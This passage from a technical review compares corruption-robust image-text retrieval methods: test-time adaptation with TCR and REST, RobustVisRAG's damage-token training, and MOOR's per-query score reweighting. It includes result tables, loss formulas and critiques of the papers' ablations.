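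The ablations also give little evidence that the added loss helps. On undamaged COCO, REST's confidence loss, which includes the added loss, reached 67.2% when used alone, compared with 67.4% for TCR's simpler version. The full methods reached 69.4% for REST and 68.9% for TCR.

#### Recall on damaged photographs

The table gives image-to-text R@1 for BLIP at the highest severity. In the "one type" columns, the model adapts to each of 16 corruptions separately. In the "mixed" columns, every query has a randomly chosen corruption. Tent is a general adaptation method that minimises entropy, and EATA also filters out unreliable predictions.

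| Method | COCO, one type | COCO, mixed | Flickr30K, one type | Flickr30K, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 45.0 | 45.0 | 60.6 | 61.7 |
| Tent | 43.0 | 12.8 | 60.9 | 42.3 |
| EATA | 49.3 | 38.2 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| TCR | 59.2 | 48.6 | 72.4 | 67.1 |
| REST | 60.5 | 51.8 | 75.9 | 70.3 |

With one type of damage, REST gains about 15 points on both datasets. A larger BLIP without adaptation reached only 51.8% on COCO, so adaptation helped more than a bigger model did. REST also helps when BLIP's matching head reorders the results, raising R@1 from 52.3% to 64.2%.

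On COCO images with zoom blur, REST raised R@1 from 8.4% to 37.7%, although most of the matches it started from were wrong. SHOT, another general method, lowered R@1 to 0.5%.

Some of REST's gain probably doesn't come from handling damage better. R@1 rose by about five points under glass blur and brightness changes, which do little harm even without adaptation. Adapting the same fine-tuned model to clean photographs would show how much of the improvement is general, but the published comparisons don't include this test. In those comparisons, only the queries are damaged. A blurred photograph in the gallery keeps its old embedding, so neither method makes it easier to find.

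#### Mixed damage and forgetting

Mixing the corruptions cut REST's gain on COCO from 15.5 points to 6.8 and TCR's from 14.2 to 3.6. We would expect this from the geometry. If all queries are noisy, one change to the normalisation layers can counteract the shift they share. A mixed batch of 64 has only about four queries for each of the 16 corruptions, and one adjustment has to work for all of them.

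For mixed queries, REST adds a step called gradient decoupling, which limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and adapted models' probabilities, a measure of how much the two disagree. Let G_r be the gradient of D and G_d the gradient of the adaptation loss. An update moves the parameters against the gradient, so if G_d and G_r point in broadly opposite directions, reducing the adaptation loss increases the disagreement. In that case REST removes the conflicting part:

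if G_d·G_r ≥ 0: G = exp(−D) G_d

if G_d·G_r < 0: G = exp(−D) [G_d − (G_d·G_r / ‖G_r‖²) G_r]

For example, if G_r is (1, 0) and G_d is (−0.5, 1), the corrected gradient points along (0, 1). The factor exp(−D) also shrinks the gradient as the models diverge.

Li, Yang and Peng prove that the corrected gradient never conflicts with G_r, but this protects the original behaviour only for small steps and for the queries in the current batch. The protection also depends on the optimiser. TCR uses AdamW, which rescales the step for each parameter separately. If REST also uses AdamW, the actual step can point in a different direction from the corrected gradient.

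On mixed COCO queries, decoupling raised Tent's R@1 from 12.8% to 46.5% but REST's only from 50.4% to 51.8%. Decoupling therefore mainly prevents collapse. Even with it, Tent scored only 1.5 points higher than the unadapted model.

#### Too few queries

Li, Yang and Peng used batches of 64 for image-text search. The formulas show why much smaller batches would cause problems. With a single query, TCR's temporary gallery contains one caption with a probability of 1, so the entropy is already zero. The query is also its own average, so there is no spread for the spread loss to act on. REST can still compare the query with its ten cluster centres, but its spread loss fails in the same way.

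The methods don't need a long stream, however. Flickr30K's 1,000 test photographs fill only 16 batches. A small service could collect queries until it has a full batch, though the first users would get unadapted results.

The queries also need to be varied. If 64 customers photograph the same jacket after an advertisement, the photos' embeddings should be close together, but the spread loss would push them apart. Queries with no correct item in the gallery are also a risk, because the confidence loss would still reward the model for choosing an item. COCO and Flickr30K contain no such queries.

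REST took 101 seconds of GPU time on COCO's 5,000 photographs and Tent took 102, or about 20 milliseconds per photograph. The comparison omits the unadapted model's time, which should be considerably shorter because that model needs no gradients.

### Training on damaged pages

RobustVisRAG adds robustness through training, before the search system goes into use. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained it on the clean VisRAG pages and on a synthetic set of 362,110 question-page pairs with damaged pages. They used the photographed pages only for testing.

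#### A one-way token and two losses

In the vision encoder, each patch's vector normally draws on all the other patches. RobustVisRAG adds one extra vector, or token, that draws on every patch, but no patch can draw on it. The token is meant to collect information about the damage, so that the patch vectors can represent the content. The system drops the token at search time, which doesn't change the page's embedding because the patches never use the token. The search therefore takes no more computation than before.

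The attention pattern alone doesn't make the token represent damage, so training adds a loss for this. Let n be the token's vector for one page, n₊ its vector for another page with the same type of damage, and n₋ its vector for a page with a different type:

damage loss = max(0, ‖n − n₊‖² − ‖n − n₋‖² + δ)

The loss is zero once pages with the same damage are closer together than pages with different damage by at least δ.

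The other loss uses a clean and a damaged copy of the same page. With xᵢ for a patch vector from the clean copy and yᵢ for the same patch in the damaged copy, it is

content loss = average over patches of [1 − cos(yᵢ, xᵢ) + |cos(yᵢ, n)| + λ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖²]

The first and last terms make the damaged page's vectors match the clean ones, and the middle term makes them perpendicular to the damage token. Training minimises a weighted sum of these two losses and the usual contrastive loss for matching questions to pages.

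#### Gains and ablation

The table gives MRR@10 multiplied by 100. Chen, Liu and colleagues reported the ablations only for damaged pages.

| Version | Clean | Synthetic damage | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VisRAG retriever | 77.6 | 66.0 | 56.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on clean and damaged pages | 78.4 | 68.7 | 58.3 |
| Adversarial training | 78.4 | 69.1 | 59.4 |
| RobustVisRAG without either added loss | – | 66.3 | 56.9 |
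| RobustVisRAG without the content loss | – | 67.5 | 58.2 |
| RobustVisRAG with two-way attention | – | 69.1 | 60.3 |
| RobustVisRAG without the damage loss | – | 69.2 | 61.9 |
| RobustVisRAG, complete | 80.1 | 73.2 | 63.8 |

The complete method gained 7.3 points on both synthetic damage and photographed pages. The gain on photographed pages is more impressive because the model had never trained on photographed shadows or creases.

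Ordinary fine-tuning on damaged pages gained only 1.8 points on the photographs. It trains the model to match each question to a damaged page, but not to give the damaged page and its clean original the same embedding.

Adversarial training with FARE, which teaches a vision encoder to resist small pixel changes chosen to disturb it, gained 2.9 points. The training limits the size of these changes. A shadow or a long exposure changes the pixels by much more than that limit, and in a regular pattern that changes within the limit could not produce.

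The ablation is too imprecise to establish small gains. Without the two added losses, the token cannot influence the patches, so training should be equivalent to ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. But that version scored 66.3 on synthetic damage, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 68.7. Either the two runs differed in some other way, or results vary by a couple of points between runs. In both cases, the 1.9 points that the damage loss adds on photographed pages could be noise, though the 5.6 points from the content loss are less likely to be.

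The same training also improved the model that answers questions from the pages. With RobustVisRAG's search, retraining that model's vision encoder with the two added losses raised accuracy on photographed pages from 44.7% to 55.4%. This accounts for 10.7 points of the system's total gain of 12.4, and better search accounts for the other 1.7. When the model received the correct page instead of the top search result, retraining raised accuracy by only 6.4 points. Better reading should help at least as much when the model has the correct page, and the paper doesn't explain why it helped less.

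#### Does the causal language add anything?

Chen, Liu and colleagues present the method as causal. In their diagram, content and damage both cause the image, and the image determines the embedding. They want the embedding the model would produce if someone intervened and set the damage to "none", written in causal notation as do(D = d₀).

The paired pages already supply that intervention. A program takes a clean page and changes only the damage, so the clean copy is exactly what the page looks like with the damage set to "none". The instruction to match the two copies can be written without a causal diagram, and it is the part of the method with the strongest support in the ablation.

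The causal account motivates the token and the requirement that content be independent of damage, but the loss enforces a much weaker condition. A patch vector can be perpendicular to the token and still encode blur in some other direction. In the paper's map, the tokens cluster by type of damage, which shows that they contain information about the damage but not that the patches have lost it. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to predict the type of damage from the patch vectors.

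The ablation doesn't include a version trained with the clean-to-damaged matching terms alone and no token, which would show how much the rest of the design contributes. The closest version removes the damage loss but still has the one-way token and the perpendicularity term. It kept 5.5 of the 7.3 points gained on photographed pages. Until someone tests the simpler version, paired training images are the better supported explanation for most of the gain.

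### Reweighting the scores for each query

Chen, Ye and colleagues designed MOOR to counter coarse-text drag, the loss of accuracy when a vague question is added to the photograph. MOOR needs no training and uses only the model's embeddings.

MOOR first standardises the embeddings. It subtracts the gallery's average from each dimension, divides by the gallery's standard deviation, and scales the vector back to length one. This reduces the advantage of items that resemble almost everything. (Two of the 16 models skip this step because it distorted their embeddings.) MOOR then scores every gallery item in four ways:

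- query photograph with gallery image
- question with caption
- query photograph with caption
- question with gallery image

The photograph-to-image scores serve as the anchor. For each of the other three lists, MOOR calculates the correlation r with the anchor's scores across the whole gallery and turns it into a gate:

g = max(0, r)² × max(0, 1 − r)²

The gate g is zero if a list has nothing in common with the anchor (r = 0) or repeats it (r = 1), and it peaks at r = 0.5. A list's weight is g times the variance of its scores, so a list that hardly distinguishes between items counts for little. The anchor's weight is the variance of its own scores, without a gate. The final score is the weighted average of all four.

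#### How much of the gain comes from the text

On clean queries, MOOR raised R@1 by 1.5 to 26.7 points over the ordinary joint search for all 16 models. Its scores for damaged photographs are averages over the four groups of image operations at three severities.

| Model | Joint, clean | Photo only, clean | MOOR, clean | Photo only, damaged | MOOR, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 | 70.0 |
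| SigLIP-SO400M | 67.0 | 82.6 | 83.6 | 74.3 | 78.0 |
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 76.3 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 64.6 | 84.7 | 85.2 | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 72.1 | 74.9 |

Searching with the photograph alone achieves most of the improvement on clean queries. MOOR has a clearer lead over photograph-only search on damaged photographs, although the two sets of scores come from different tables and may not be averaged the same way.

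MOOR stays so close to photograph-only search because the gate in its formula can't exceed 0.0625. If all four lists have the same variance, this limits the three that involve text to a combined 16% of the total weight. In the tests, their combined share averaged 6.5% on clean queries and no more than 7.2% under the strongest damage. The photograph-only list therefore kept more than 92% of the weight on average, even though Chen, Ye and colleagues take the rise as confirmation that the gate detects when text should take over.

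They also argue that each query needs its own balance of image and text. The weight that gave the best R@1 for each query averaged between 0.52 and 0.58 for each model, with considerable variation. But for a single query, R@1 is either 0 or 1, and many weights usually give the same result. The "best" weight then depends on how the researchers break ties, so this is weak evidence for any particular balance.

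#### When the target is missing from the photograph

MOOR gives a text score much weight only if it partly agrees with the photograph. If a crop removes the flower and leaves only a garden wall, the anchor ranks pictures of walls first. A question about flowers correctly favours flowers, but its scores barely correlate with the anchor's. At r = 0.05 the gate on the text score is 0.002, so the question has almost no effect and MOOR retrieves pictures of walls. Even if it had more weight, the question "What flower is this?" could only narrow the results to flowers.

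MOOR's results under the strongest cropping and downscaling are mixed. It lowered R@1 by 7.4 points for Ops-MM-7B, 5.5 for Ops-MM-2B, 4.5 for RzenEmbed-7B and 1.4 for SigLIP2. The first three have the best joint search on clean queries. They seem to make good use of the question when the photograph is poor, and MOOR prevents this by giving nearly all the weight to the photograph.

The other twelve models gained, and eleven of them gained more than on clean queries. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B rose by 37.4 points. These gains are consistent with the explanation, because the operations often leave enough of the target for a search. A direct test of the failure would have to separate photographs in which the target is completely gone from those in which part of it remains.

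### What each method needs

| | TCR and REST | RobustVisRAG | MOOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | none | matching questions and pages | none |
| Clean copies of damaged images | none | yes, during training | none |
| Access to the model's weights | yes, during use | yes, during training | no, only embeddings |
| New gallery embeddings | no | yes, once | only if image and text share one vector |
| Extra work during a search | gradient updates for each batch | none | four scores for every gallery item |
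| Damage in the main tests | queries | stored pages | queries |

RobustVisRAG needs clean copies, which a developer can easily provide by starting with clean pages and adding the damage with a program. It also requires embedding the gallery again, which is a greater burden for a large archive but happens only once. Its advantage is that it is the only one of these methods tested on damage to the stored items.

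If an MLLM embedder has stored one joint vector per item, the operator must re-embed every image and caption separately to use MOOR. MOOR also needs the scores of all gallery items to calculate its correlations and variances. Scoring every item is trivial for SnapBench's 9,085 items, but large search engines save time by never scoring most of the gallery. They could estimate the statistics from a random sample of items.

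Customers of a commercial embedding service usually can't update the model, which rules out REST, RobustVisRAG and the full version of TCR. They can still use a version of TCR that only adjusts the finished query embeddings. On damaged Flickr30K photographs, Li, Hu and colleagues found that this version raised average R@1 from 60.6% to 69.4%, about three quarters of the full method's gain. It still needs a batch of queries with similar damage, because it relies on the same averages as the full method.
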